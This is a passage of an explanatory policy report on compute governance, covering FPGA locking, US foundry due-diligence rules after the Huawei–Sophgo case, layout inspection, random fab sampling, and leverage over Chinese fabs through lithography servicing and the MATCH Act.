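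The number of FPGAs in circulation makes tracking harder still. AMD's *From Invention to AI Acceleration* reports that the company and its predecessor have shipped more than 3 billion FPGAs and related chips to over 7,000 customers. Many of those chips pass through distributors or end up in products that their owners later resell. A missile needs just a few chips, and if only one in 100,000 of those shipped reached the wrong buyer, that would be 30,000 chips.

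The comparison is most relevant to someone who wants one FPGA for private computing, since nobody could realistically find that chip, and less relevant to large clusters. Training a large model takes a great many FPGA boards with high-bandwidth memory, which cost thousands of dollars each and have far fewer buyers. Anyone buying that many would stand out much more than someone buying missile parts. Running an existing model falls in between because it may take only one large board, which a smuggler could carry in a suitcase.

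### What would stay on sale under a Western lock

If the United States and its allies required their FPGA makers to lock every new chip to approved configurations, the rule would cover at least 94% of current sales and all the FPGAs known to generate text at a useful speed. Buyers could still get Chinese FPGAs, and older Western ones from stock or secondhand.

The Chinese parts would be more than enough for ordinary private computing. Even Gowin's cheaper chips have room for an open-source processor core, and open-source tools can program some of them without Gowin's software.

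They would be much less useful for AI. Anlogic plans to add support to its 28 nm and older range for memory that transfers 2,400 megabits per second on each data line. A 64-line bank at that rate delivers 19.2 gigabytes per second, which limits a 4-gigabyte model to about 5 tokens per second, compared with 115 on the U280. Matching the U280's bandwidth would take 24 such banks, and the user would have to split the model among many boards. Anlogic's plan for its larger FPGAs includes DDR5, a faster version of ordinary memory, but not high-bandwidth memory. The company could add high-bandwidth memory later, because it intends the new design to combine different kinds of die in one package.

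A Western lock could speed up this development. Researchers, chip designers and people who distrust their governments would have a new reason to buy Chinese FPGAs, and Anlogic, which set up a subsidiary in Singapore in October 2025, is already looking for customers abroad. Western governments could ban imports of unlocked FPGAs, but customs officers would then have the same trouble keeping small chips out that they now have stopping exports to Russia.

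China could close most of the gap by requiring its makers to lock their chips with keys held by a Chinese regulator, perhaps in return for a say in how the Western lock worked. Anlogic already has technology for loading configurations securely, and its next chips are due to support both Chinese and international methods for encryption and signatures. Without such an agreement, a lock on the largest Western FPGAs would still restrict AI use for some years. Locking small ones as well would inconvenience many legitimate users, and close substitutes would remain on sale.

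## Screening foundry customers and inspecting layouts

Anyone who orders a custom chip has to give the foundry the complete layout, so the foundry can refuse an unwanted design before making any wafers. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC, the world's largest foundry, had unknowingly made AI chips for a company it was barred from supplying. The case led the United States to change its rules.

### Huawei dies ordered through Sophgo

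In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B processor that TSMC had made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Huawei was on the US Entity List, so TSMC could not legally make such a chip for it.

The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo was not on the list, as Clarke points out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, and it denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty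 of $1 billion or more.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes a report that Huawei obtained about two million TSMC dies through shell companies, and adds that only 75% of Huawei's AI chips survive packaging. If Huawei had put all the dies into the newer Ascend 910C, which takes two, it would have had about 750,000 working accelerators, more than 180 times the 4,100 needed to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Tom's Hardware doubted that the 910C contained any TSMC dies, but Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights later found them in several samples.

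TSMC had the layout from the start, but outsiders made the discovery by examining a finished product. Tom's Hardware identifies the die as the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made openly for Huawei until American restrictions ended that business in 2020. If so, TSMC might have caught the order by comparing the new layout with those in its archive.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule for foundries and packaging companies in January 2025. Until then, foundries had relied mainly on what customers told them and on a few warning signs, such as a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the export thresholds and that customers may misstate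 a chip's performance.

The rule reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packagers must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is an advanced AI chip for data centers under entry 3A090.a. They need a license to export it unless they can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

| Evidence | Who could use it in 2025 | Change in November 2026 |
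|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved the designer | 33 companies at first, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple | None |
| The designer is "authorized" | Designers based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, without a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country | None |
| The foundry packages the chip and confirms its transistor count | Any designer | Closed to designers from China, Russia, Singapore and other listed countries |
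| An approved packager confirms the count | Any designer, through one of 24 packagers | Closed to the same designers |

A foundry does the most paperwork for authorized designers. It fills in a vetting form for each one, with questions about whether the company is genuine, appears on a government screening list or seems to be overpaying, and whether the chips' final destination is only a freight forwarder. Every quarter, it sends BIS the form, the product names and the number of chips sold.

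To pass the transistor test, the finished package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry or packager estimates the number by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. The test applies to the whole package because a packager can combine several smaller dies into one powerful product. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the 2025 rule raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

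BIS chose the process node and the transistor count because companies can verify them. It considered design files less useful because contracts may forbid a foundry from analyzing them and it is hard to determine a chip's performance from its design file. But transistor count is a crude measure of AI performance. Nvidia's V100, with about 21 billion transistors, would pass the transistor-count check, although 25,700 V100s could carry out the 10²⁵-operation training run.

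### The rule in late 2026

The rule is in force, and BIS has recently made it stricter. The latest changes took effect on November 19, and public comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the bureau wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through front companies in Southeast Asia. A designer can no longer rely on a transistor count if it or its ultimate parent company is based in one of the listed countries. Chinese companies can't join the approved list either, so their foundries generally need a license.

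TSMC has told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains an American license, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule changed. TSMC's guidance also requires closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in other countries. Such checks might have helped in the Sophgo case, where the problem was who would receive the chips.

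Authorized designers can keep that status without applying for approval until December 31, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from April 13. After December 31, a designer will count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying.

### Extending the rule to mature nodes

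Chips made on 28 nm and older processes fall outside the presumption. A foundry still may not knowingly supply a sanctioned company, but it doesn't have to show that a 28 nm chip is harmless. TSMC has gone somewhat further for the Chinese customers affected by the new rule. Those customers can use its 28 and 40 nm processes only if the chip has no high-bandwidth memory and needs no advanced packaging. Google's first TPU and Nvidia's M40 would meet those conditions.

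The government couldn't extend the rule to 28 nm chips just by changing the node, because no single 28 nm die could reach the 30-billion-transistor limit. At the M40's density, the largest die that lithography machines can expose would hold about 11 billion transistors. A useful threshold would have to be well below the M40's 8 billion, and a limit on die area would be easier to check than a transistor count.

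An extension would need to cover many more companies than the present rule does. Only about half a dozen foundries make chips at 16/14 nm or below, while several dozen offer mature nodes. But the ten largest earn well over 90% of the industry's revenue, so a government could begin with those. Three of the ten, SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip, are Chinese.

In June 2024, the industry association SEMI forecast how the world's chipmaking capacity would be divided in 2025. The figures measure capacity in 200-millimeter wafers, or the same area of larger ones, and include memory and other chips as well as logic.

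| Place | Wafers per month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.1 million | 30% |
| Taiwan | 5.8 million | 17% |
| South Korea | 5.4 million | 16% |
| Japan | 4.7 million | 14% |
| The Americas | 3.2 million | 9% |
| Europe and the Middle East | 2.7 million | 8% |
| Southeast Asia | 1.8 million | 5% |

Most of this capacity is for older nodes. In a later forecast, SEMI put capacity in 2025 at 14 million wafers a month at 50 nm and older, and 2.2 million at 7 nm and below. The research firm TrendForce estimated in 2023 that China had 29% of the world's foundry capacity at 28 nm and older and would have 33% by 2027. China has no reason to enforce an American rule.

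The work of inspecting layouts depends more on the number of designs than the number of wafers, because a foundry has to examine each layout only once. TSMC made 11,878 products for 522 customers in 2024, according to its annual report. If three quarters of those products used mature nodes and a typical product stays in production for six years, TSMC would receive about 1,500 new mature-node layouts a year. If TSMC has a quarter of the world's mature foundry capacity, the worldwide total would be about 6,000 a year, not counting small shuttle designs.

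Software could handle that many layouts, but it is a large number for human reviewers. A size threshold would remove most of them, because most mature-node chips are small parts such as microcontrollers, display drivers and power controllers. If one layout in twenty exceeded 200 square millimeters, reviewers worldwide would have about 300 to look at each year. Vetting every customer would be harder, since China alone had 3,626 chip-design companies in 2024, according to Wei Shaojun, the Tsinghua professor who proposed stacking memory on 14 nm chips.

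### What a foundry can read from a layout

A foundry can measure some features of a layout with certainty, but it has to infer what the chip is for:

| Feature | How software finds it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Design-rule results | Checks widths and spacings | Only that the fab can print the chip |
| Die size | Reads the outline | An upper limit on computing power |
| Transistor count | Counts the places where a gate crosses active silicon | The chip's complexity |
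| Arithmetic array | Looks for one block repeated in a grid | An AI accelerator, or a chip for radar or video |
| High-bandwidth memory interface | Looks for the standard pattern of contacts | A processor that handles a great deal of data |
| Fast links | Looks for rows of transceivers near the edge | Chips meant to work together, or a network switch |

An AI accelerator can be easy to spot in a chip's layout. On Google's first TPU, a grid of 65,536 multiply-accumulate circuits and one large memory fill more than half the die. Software could flag such a chip without tracing its wiring, and a reviewer could then ask the customer what it was for.

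The foundry could also recover the circuit. Rajarathnam and colleagues (2020), in *ReGDS*, tested how much a dishonest foundry could learn from a customer's GDSII file. Their software finds the transistors in the drawing, follows the metal connections and matches small groups of transistors to gates in the foundry's component library. It recovered the complete network of gates in every test, on circuits with up to millions of transistors. They meant this as a warning to designers, but a foundry could use the same method to check designs for a regulator.

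The recovered network is a netlist like the one a cloud provider receives for an FPGA, and classifiers have the same difficulty telling an accelerator from other chips with many multipliers. Foundries have the advantage that a customer who pays millions for masks usually has a product to sell and can explain it. The check would hardly affect a small RISC-V processor for private computing, because it has no large arithmetic array.

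### Comparing finished chips with their layouts

Inspectors may also need to check whether a fab has made what the approved layout shows. A dishonest fab could, for example, leave out or weaken an on-chip control. The most direct test, which destroys the chip, is to photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout.

Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this method on four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. After the chips had been made, one group altered the layout files in 40 places so that they no longer quite matched the silicon. The other group had to find the differences. It found 37 of the 40, and all three it missed were on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

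The method therefore works well on mature nodes, though the results at 28 nm suggest that it becomes harder as features shrink. These changes were also much subtler than most violations inspectors would look for. If a fab had made an accelerator instead of a declared display driver, inspectors could quickly tell with an ordinary microscope. Electron microscopy would matter most for chips with an on-chip control, because changing a few gates could disable the control.

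### Registered fabs and random inspection

The registry of fabs that Aarne and Petrie propose would also cover some chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would visit fabs at random to check that production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that each registered machine was still on its assigned line.

Oversight would be much stricter at fabs that make guarantee processors, the chips at the center of flexHEG. Representatives of rival blocs would be on site at all times, alongside security cameras. Where possible, machines would be locked to the approved design and need the international body's permission to make anything else. Chips from each line would go to randomly chosen testing centers, and outside researchers would receive samples to attack. Anyone trying to insert a backdoor would have to defeat several of these safeguards at once.

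Aarne and Petrie also suggest intensive tests on a small random sample of finished flexHEG devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If a fraction *p* of all devices is tested and *n* of them are bad, the probability of testing at least one bad device is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a batch of 1,000 bad devices this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The result depends heavily on the number of bad devices:

| Bad devices | Chance of testing at least one, at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100 |
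|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling would probably expose an attempt to build a large cluster from compromised devices, but it would probably miss them if there were only ten, which might be enough to steal a model's weights. The formula also assumes that the test always detects a compromised device.

Ordinary fabs wouldn't hand over all their products for sampling, but visits can achieve something similar. The 10²⁵-operation training run would need 7,300 wafers of M40-class chips, and a fab with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month could start them all in less than six days. If each wafer takes 60 days to process, some would be in the building for about 65 days. Four visits on random days of the year would have a 54% chance of including at least one in that period, and twelve would have a 90% chance.

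Wafers move through a fab in lots of about 25. Once all 7,300 were in process, they would make up about 9% of the wafers in the building. Inspectors who looked at wafers from 50 random lots would then have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 7,300. The inspectors would need access to every part of the fab and a record of the registered designs to compare with the wafers. They could also check the masks.

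### Fabs that nobody declares

None of this helps with an unregistered fab. Its chips aren't in the population being sampled, so inspectors have no chance of finding one, however many they test, until they learn that the fab exists.

An undeclared fab could be small. Spread over a year, the M40-class run would take about 600 wafers a month, and the purpose-built 28 nm design would take fewer than 200. The fab would still need a clean room, specialized gases, very pure water and hundreds of machines, but a government might disguise it as a research center or a power electronics plant.

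Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to do much of the searching. Agencies could study satellite images, investigate possible front companies, and watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behavior. Intelligence agencies have found undeclared nuclear facilities this way. In 2007, for example, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that international inspectors had never visited. A registry of chipmaking equipment would give them another lead, because a machine missing from its registered line might be in use elsewhere.

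*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes monitoring the main inputs to chipmaking as well as the fabs, with a formal right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programs, with better protection for informants, among its ways to check compliance. These programs could be valuable because even a small fab depends on many engineers and suppliers, any of whom might report it.

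Nobody has published a test of such a search on chip fabs, so it is hard to say how well it would work. A state would also have to hide the data center for the training run, which would draw tens of megawatts or more and might be easier to find than the fab. If the state only wanted chips for running existing models, it could spread them across many ordinary buildings, and then the fab might be the best target for a search.

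### Trade secrets and cost

Chip designers have good reason to object if foundries start interpreting their layouts. Samsung and Intel make chips for customers who may also be their competitors, though TSMC doesn't sell chips of its own design. Legal protection for layouts is also growing. Chen (2026) reports in *China tightens chip layout design protection to strengthen domestic semiconductor innovation* that China has introduced stricter registration requirements and stronger enforcement.

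A foundry could avoid much of the confidentiality problem by sending the regulator only a few measurements, such as die area, transistor count and the presence of high-bandwidth memory, instead of the layout. For chips that exceeded a threshold, an independent laboratory could examine the layout file, as with rented FPGAs. Customers would still have to change contracts that forbid such analysis.

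The direct cost of vetting designers appears modest. BIS estimated that postponing the April deadline would add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours per designer. Interrupted production can cost far more. Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule, according to the Financial Times. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, warns that the rule threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars because it covers decade-old 16 and 14 nm processes.

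The same presumption at 28 nm and older would disrupt many more products. A car can contain hundreds of mature-node chips, and a delay to one of them can stop the assembly line. It would be safer to clear small chips automatically and require evidence only for the largest dies or those with fast memory.

### States that screen for themselves

American law reaches foreign foundries through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. But Washington depends on other governments to investigate companies and punish violations in their own territory. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, June 2026) reported that unauthorized exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan, and that its leaders were uneasy about restricting the industry. By November, Taiwan planned to align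 its regulations with the American rule as part of a trade agreement, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026).

The United States is also threatening governments that tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences. This pressure may work on countries that depend on American chips and trade.

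Screening and inspection are much less likely to work on China, which could order SMIC to make accelerators without on-chip controls and certify that the fab had followed the rules. A state's own report is weak evidence when that state is the suspected violator. The inspectors from rival blocs that Aarne and Petrie suggest would solve this only if China agreed to admit them, and it would probably want Chinese inspectors in American and Taiwanese fabs in return. Without such an agreement, other governments would have little influence over Chinese fabs beyond the equipment, parts and maintenance that those fabs still buy from abroad.

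## Servicing and spare parts as leverage over older fabs

A government that can't inspect a fab may still have influence over the companies that maintain the fab's machines. This gives it the most leverage over fabs that use immersion scanners, the lithography machines that print the finest layers of a 28 nm chip. It has much less leverage over fabs running 65 nm and older processes, because they can use simpler machines that more people know how to repair.

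### How a scanner prints a layer

A scanner projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. A lens shrinks the pattern fourfold while the mask and wafer move in opposite directions past a narrow strip of light. The fab then develops the film and etches or adds material through its openings. It repeats this for every layer, and at 28 nm each layer has to line up with those below it to within a few nanometers.

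The finest pattern a scanner can print depends on its light and its lens:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion scanner holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the maximum numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. With 193 nm light, this reduces the narrowest line it can print in a single exposure from 52 to 36 nm. The finest lines on a typical 28 nm chip are about 45 nm wide, so an immersion scanner can print them in a single exposure but a dry scanner can't.

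| Scanner | Light source | Theoretical limit | Processes whose finest layers it prints | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | Mercury lamp, 365 nm | 140 nm | 350 nm and older | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| KrF | Krypton fluoride laser, 248 nm | 67 nm | 250 to 130 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Dry ArF | Argon fluoride laser, 193 nm | 52 nm | 90 and 65 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| Immersion ArF | The same laser, with water | 36 nm | 45 to 7 nm | ASML, Nikon |

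Below 28 nm, fabs expose the finest layers more than once. Newer fabs still use older types of scanner for coarse layers, so a 28 nm line needs several types.

The light source in a lithography machine needs the most regular replacement, because electric discharges in the laser erode its electrodes and use up its gas. Ultraviolet light slowly damages the lenses and their coatings, and the stages that carry the mask and wafer have motors, hoses and position sensors that can fail. Even without a breakdown, small shifts in temperature or alignment spoil the pattern unless engineers recalibrate the machine, usually with the maker's software.

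Some spare parts for lithography machines are easier to replace than others. Several companies sell mercury lamps for i-line machines. But ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, gets its projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, and a fab could hardly make such a lens itself.

### How much Chinese fabs depend on foreign service

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition machines, station full-time engineers at their customers' fabs. In China, most of these engineers are Chinese, and some work for local subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects them to stay and do the same work for higher pay if the foreign companies leave, though ASML may send specialists from abroad for some repairs.

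Parts would be a bigger problem than labor. The lasers usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements, and unauthorized vendors already sell copies of other parts.

TechPowerUp reported in 2023 that ASML had about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines in China, citing an interview with the head of ASML's Chinese business. The figure warrants some caution because the same interview produced a claim that ASML would install 600 machines in China by 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) traced that claim to a mistranslation of a statement about ASML's yearly worldwide capacity. A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* said that most Chinese production lines use ASML or Nikon machines, including older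 models.

ASML depends on China too. It expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from there, according to Faisal. ChinaTalk says servicing machines in China provides up to 25% of an allied company's total income, but that can't be right for ASML in 2026, because the 20% also includes sales of new machines. Worldwide, ASML earned about 23% of its 2024 revenue from service and upgrades.

For older scanners, a fab has alternatives to the original maker. Independent companies refurbish and repair them, and fabs can take parts from retired machines. ASML itself still refurbishes its PAS 5500 scanners, a line that dates from 1991. Chinese fabs have even upgraded some older ASML machines without ASML's help, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. (DUV, or deep ultraviolet, covers both the KrF and ArF types.)

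### How long a fab could run without support

Published estimates range from one year to several, and none of them is firm:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Advanced machines inoperable within a year | Unnamed experts, whom ChinaTalk itself doubts |
| Tom's Hardware | Advanced ASML scanners might stop working the next year | Press report on a Dutch service ban then under discussion |
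| FDD Action | Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years" | Advocacy for a service ban |

The estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* has not been tested, because ASML kept servicing the machines. FDD Action (2026) was published by a lobbying group that supports the MATCH Act, the main American proposal to restrict servicing. Nobody has published measurements of how a fab's yield declines after the maker of its scanners stops servicing them.

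Past cutoffs suggest that fabs already in production cope better than new ones. In 2018 American suppliers withdrew from Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company that was still preparing its first production line, and the project stalled within months. But China's advanced fabs have kept running since American toolmakers had to stop servicing them in 2022. This is weak evidence about losing support for scanners, because the American companies mainly make etching, deposition and measuring machines, for which China has better substitutes than it has for scanners. Mikron, a Russian company that makes chips at 180 and 90 nm, was also still producing years after Western sanctions began in 2022.

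A fab that could no longer compete commercially might still make enough chips for one training run. If each 28 nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures and a scanner performs 200 an hour, the 7,300 wafers of M40-class chips in the earlier example would take 365 hours of scanner time. A scanner that worked only 10% of the time would finish in about five months. If poor alignment halved the yield, the fab would need twice as many wafers, which would take about ten months. A service cutoff would therefore have to stop nearly every immersion scanner in the country, or ruin their accuracy, to prevent a state from completing such a batch.

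### Why older machines give less leverage

Withholding service and spare parts gives less leverage over older machines because they are easier to repair or replace. More companies have made i-line and KrF scanners than immersion ones, more engineers have worked on them, and more secondhand machines are available for parts. Older processes also have wider lines and larger tolerances, so a worn stage or a less accurate replacement may still be good enough. Many old machines also run without regular software updates from the maker.

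A state that lost its immersion scanners could still make chips at 65 nm with dry ArF machines. Based on the density and energy losses of past Nvidia GPUs, it would need about 5.4 times as much silicon and roughly three times as much power as at 28 nm. The purpose-built design for a run of 10²⁵ operations would grow from 140,000 chips drawing 21 megawatts to about 750,000 drawing 50 to 70 megawatts. That would be a serious burden, and the network would be harder still to build. Ordinary private computing would hardly be affected, since even a processor made at 180 nm can run Linux.

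### Current American and Dutch rules

Since October 2022, American companies and citizens have needed a license to help Chinese fabs make advanced chips, which for logic means chips at 16/14 nm and below or with non-planar transistors. The rule doesn't cover fabs that make only 28 nm chips, though American suppliers still need licenses to sell to companies on the Entity List, such as SMIC. The rule also exempts Americans who work for companies based in close allied countries, so ASML can keep its American employees on such work.

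The Netherlands decides which ASML scanners may go to China. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that since September 7, 2024, Dutch licensing has covered the NXT:1970i and 1980i, two older immersion models that previously needed export licenses from Washington. The Dutch government already controlled exports of the NXT:2000i and later models. Its rules also cover some of the software and technical knowledge needed to use these machines, which gives it a way to limit servicing. But ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines that the companies could no longer sell to the same fabs.

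### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would close that gap. Faisal reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act's treatment of servicing has softened since the first draft:

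| | First version, spring 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 | Version agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing at restricted fabs | License needed, with a policy of denial | License needed | US permission needed |
| Time for allies to adopt matching rules | 150 days | 240 days, with a possible 60 more | 150 days |

The first column comes from the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, and the last column comes from Faisal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on April 22, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). Representative Michael Baumgartner's June proposal for the defense bill, published by the US House of Representatives (2026), kept the license requirement. The MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act were both still awaiting final text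 on December 4.

The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, calibration, software updates, training and even sharing good maintenance practice. It directs officials to consider controls on deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as well as whole machines. If allies don't adopt matching controls, the United States would impose its own on their companies, using the American technology in their products as the legal basis.

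The service licenses would cover almost any machine with American technology at advanced fabs, Chinese toolmakers and certain named companies. For "chokepoint" machines, which include immersion scanners, they would apply throughout China, even at a fab that makes only 28 nm chips. Existing fabs owned by companies from outside China and the other listed countries would be exempt, and the act would expire after five years.

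The change from denial to licensing may be smaller than it looks. One clause in the substitute requires officials to certify that they review service licenses under "the same standard". This could refer to the presumption of denial that the preceding clause sets for exports, or it could mean that allies must apply the same test as Washington. The final wording matters for older fabs because officials who can approve service could offer it in exchange for inspections, while a fab that has already lost its service has less reason to cooperate.

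The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that American companies have obeyed strict rules while foreign competitors kept the business. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* calls servicing a loophole and says the sales ban would cover immersion scanners for both advanced and older chips. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) reported that the April revisions kept the nationwide limit on those scanners.

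The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding what a Dutch company may sell. On November 26, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that tighter limits give China more reason to build its own machines. Beijing has called the American bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

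ChinaTalk cites 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. The comparison is inexact because Washington has negotiated with The Hague and Tokyo about chip machines for years. But a service ban still needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to work well, and a long public dispute would give Chinese fabs time to stock up on parts. The substitute mentions the danger of stockpiling while allies negotiate.

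### Chinese scanners

China's main scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), has long sold machines for older processes. In 2023 it announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm, the SSA800-10W. SMIC has been testing a 28 nm prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. The prototype's developers hope to reach 7 nm by exposing each layer several times.

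Neither announcement shows that a fab can rely on these machines every day. The Swiss bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, The Next Web reports. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that too few machines are in production to affect the chip market soon, but that they could eventually support a separate Chinese supply of mature-node chips. If UBS is right, leverage over 28 nm fabs could shrink considerably before the MATCH Act expired.

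Copying ASML's machines has proved difficult. TrendForce relayed an unconfirmed report of a mishap during an attempt to reverse-engineer one. *China DUV Risks For ASML*, by an investor who writes as helioscapitalpartner, estimates that the extra downtime of a Chinese scanner would cost a fab $322 million in revenue, before counting lower yield. On that estimate, a commercial fab would lose money by using a Chinese scanner even if it were free, though a government that wanted chips without on-chip controls could cover the loss.

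### Registering and locking machines

Governments could also try to keep a register of scanners. Scanners would be far easier to register than chips because few companies make them, an immersion model costs nearly $90 million, and moving one requires specialists to take it apart and realign it. The register could start with the makers' sales and service records. It would be least reliable for old i-line and KrF scanners, many of which have changed hands several times.

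Remote disabling would be more drastic. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced scanners at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Those machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which no fab needs for 28 nm chips, and ASML may not be able to disable older models this way. A government could require a remote shutoff in new scanners, but buyers would worry about sabotage and political pressure, and Chinese fabs would have another reason to buy from SMEE. A fault or a stolen key could also stop production at fabs that had broken no rule.

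Aarne and Petrie propose a narrower lock, which would restrict machines to producing one approved design, but only in plants that make flexHEG's guarantee processors. Such a lock suits a plant that makes one product for years and already has inspectors on site.

A scanner lock would be much harder to use in an ordinary foundry. A scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask and cannot distinguish an accelerator from a display driver. The lock would have to recognize approved masks, so someone would need to inspect each mask and certify that it belonged to an approved layout. If TSMC receives about 1,500 new mature-node layouts a year and each needs 30 masks, inspectors would have to certify 45,000 masks a year at that company. Checking each layout once, before it goes to the mask maker, would take far less work. The lock could still catch a fab that tried to use unapproved masks, but only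 on machines new enough to have it.

### Harm to other users of older chips

A service cutoff would also affect people outside AI. China has close to a third of the world's foundry capacity at mature nodes, and cars and medical devices depend heavily on these chips. When China blocked exports from the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese factory in October 2025, carmakers including Honda cut production within weeks, although the missing parts were simple and cheap. Makers of medical devices may need a regulator's approval to replace a chip, so they can't switch suppliers quickly either.

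CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or service would also reduce memory output during a worldwide shortage, because China's two largest memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on the company. Prices would rise for ordinary computers and for data centers, including American ones.

Governments could limit the damage by restricting service only for immersion scanners at fabs suspected of making ungoverned accelerators, and by licensing routine maintenance elsewhere. Parts might then move from permitted fabs to restricted ones, especially within one company, so suppliers would have to record which machine each laser or lens went into. Extending the restrictions to i-line, KrF and dry ArF machines would provide the least leverage and put many more ordinary products at risk.
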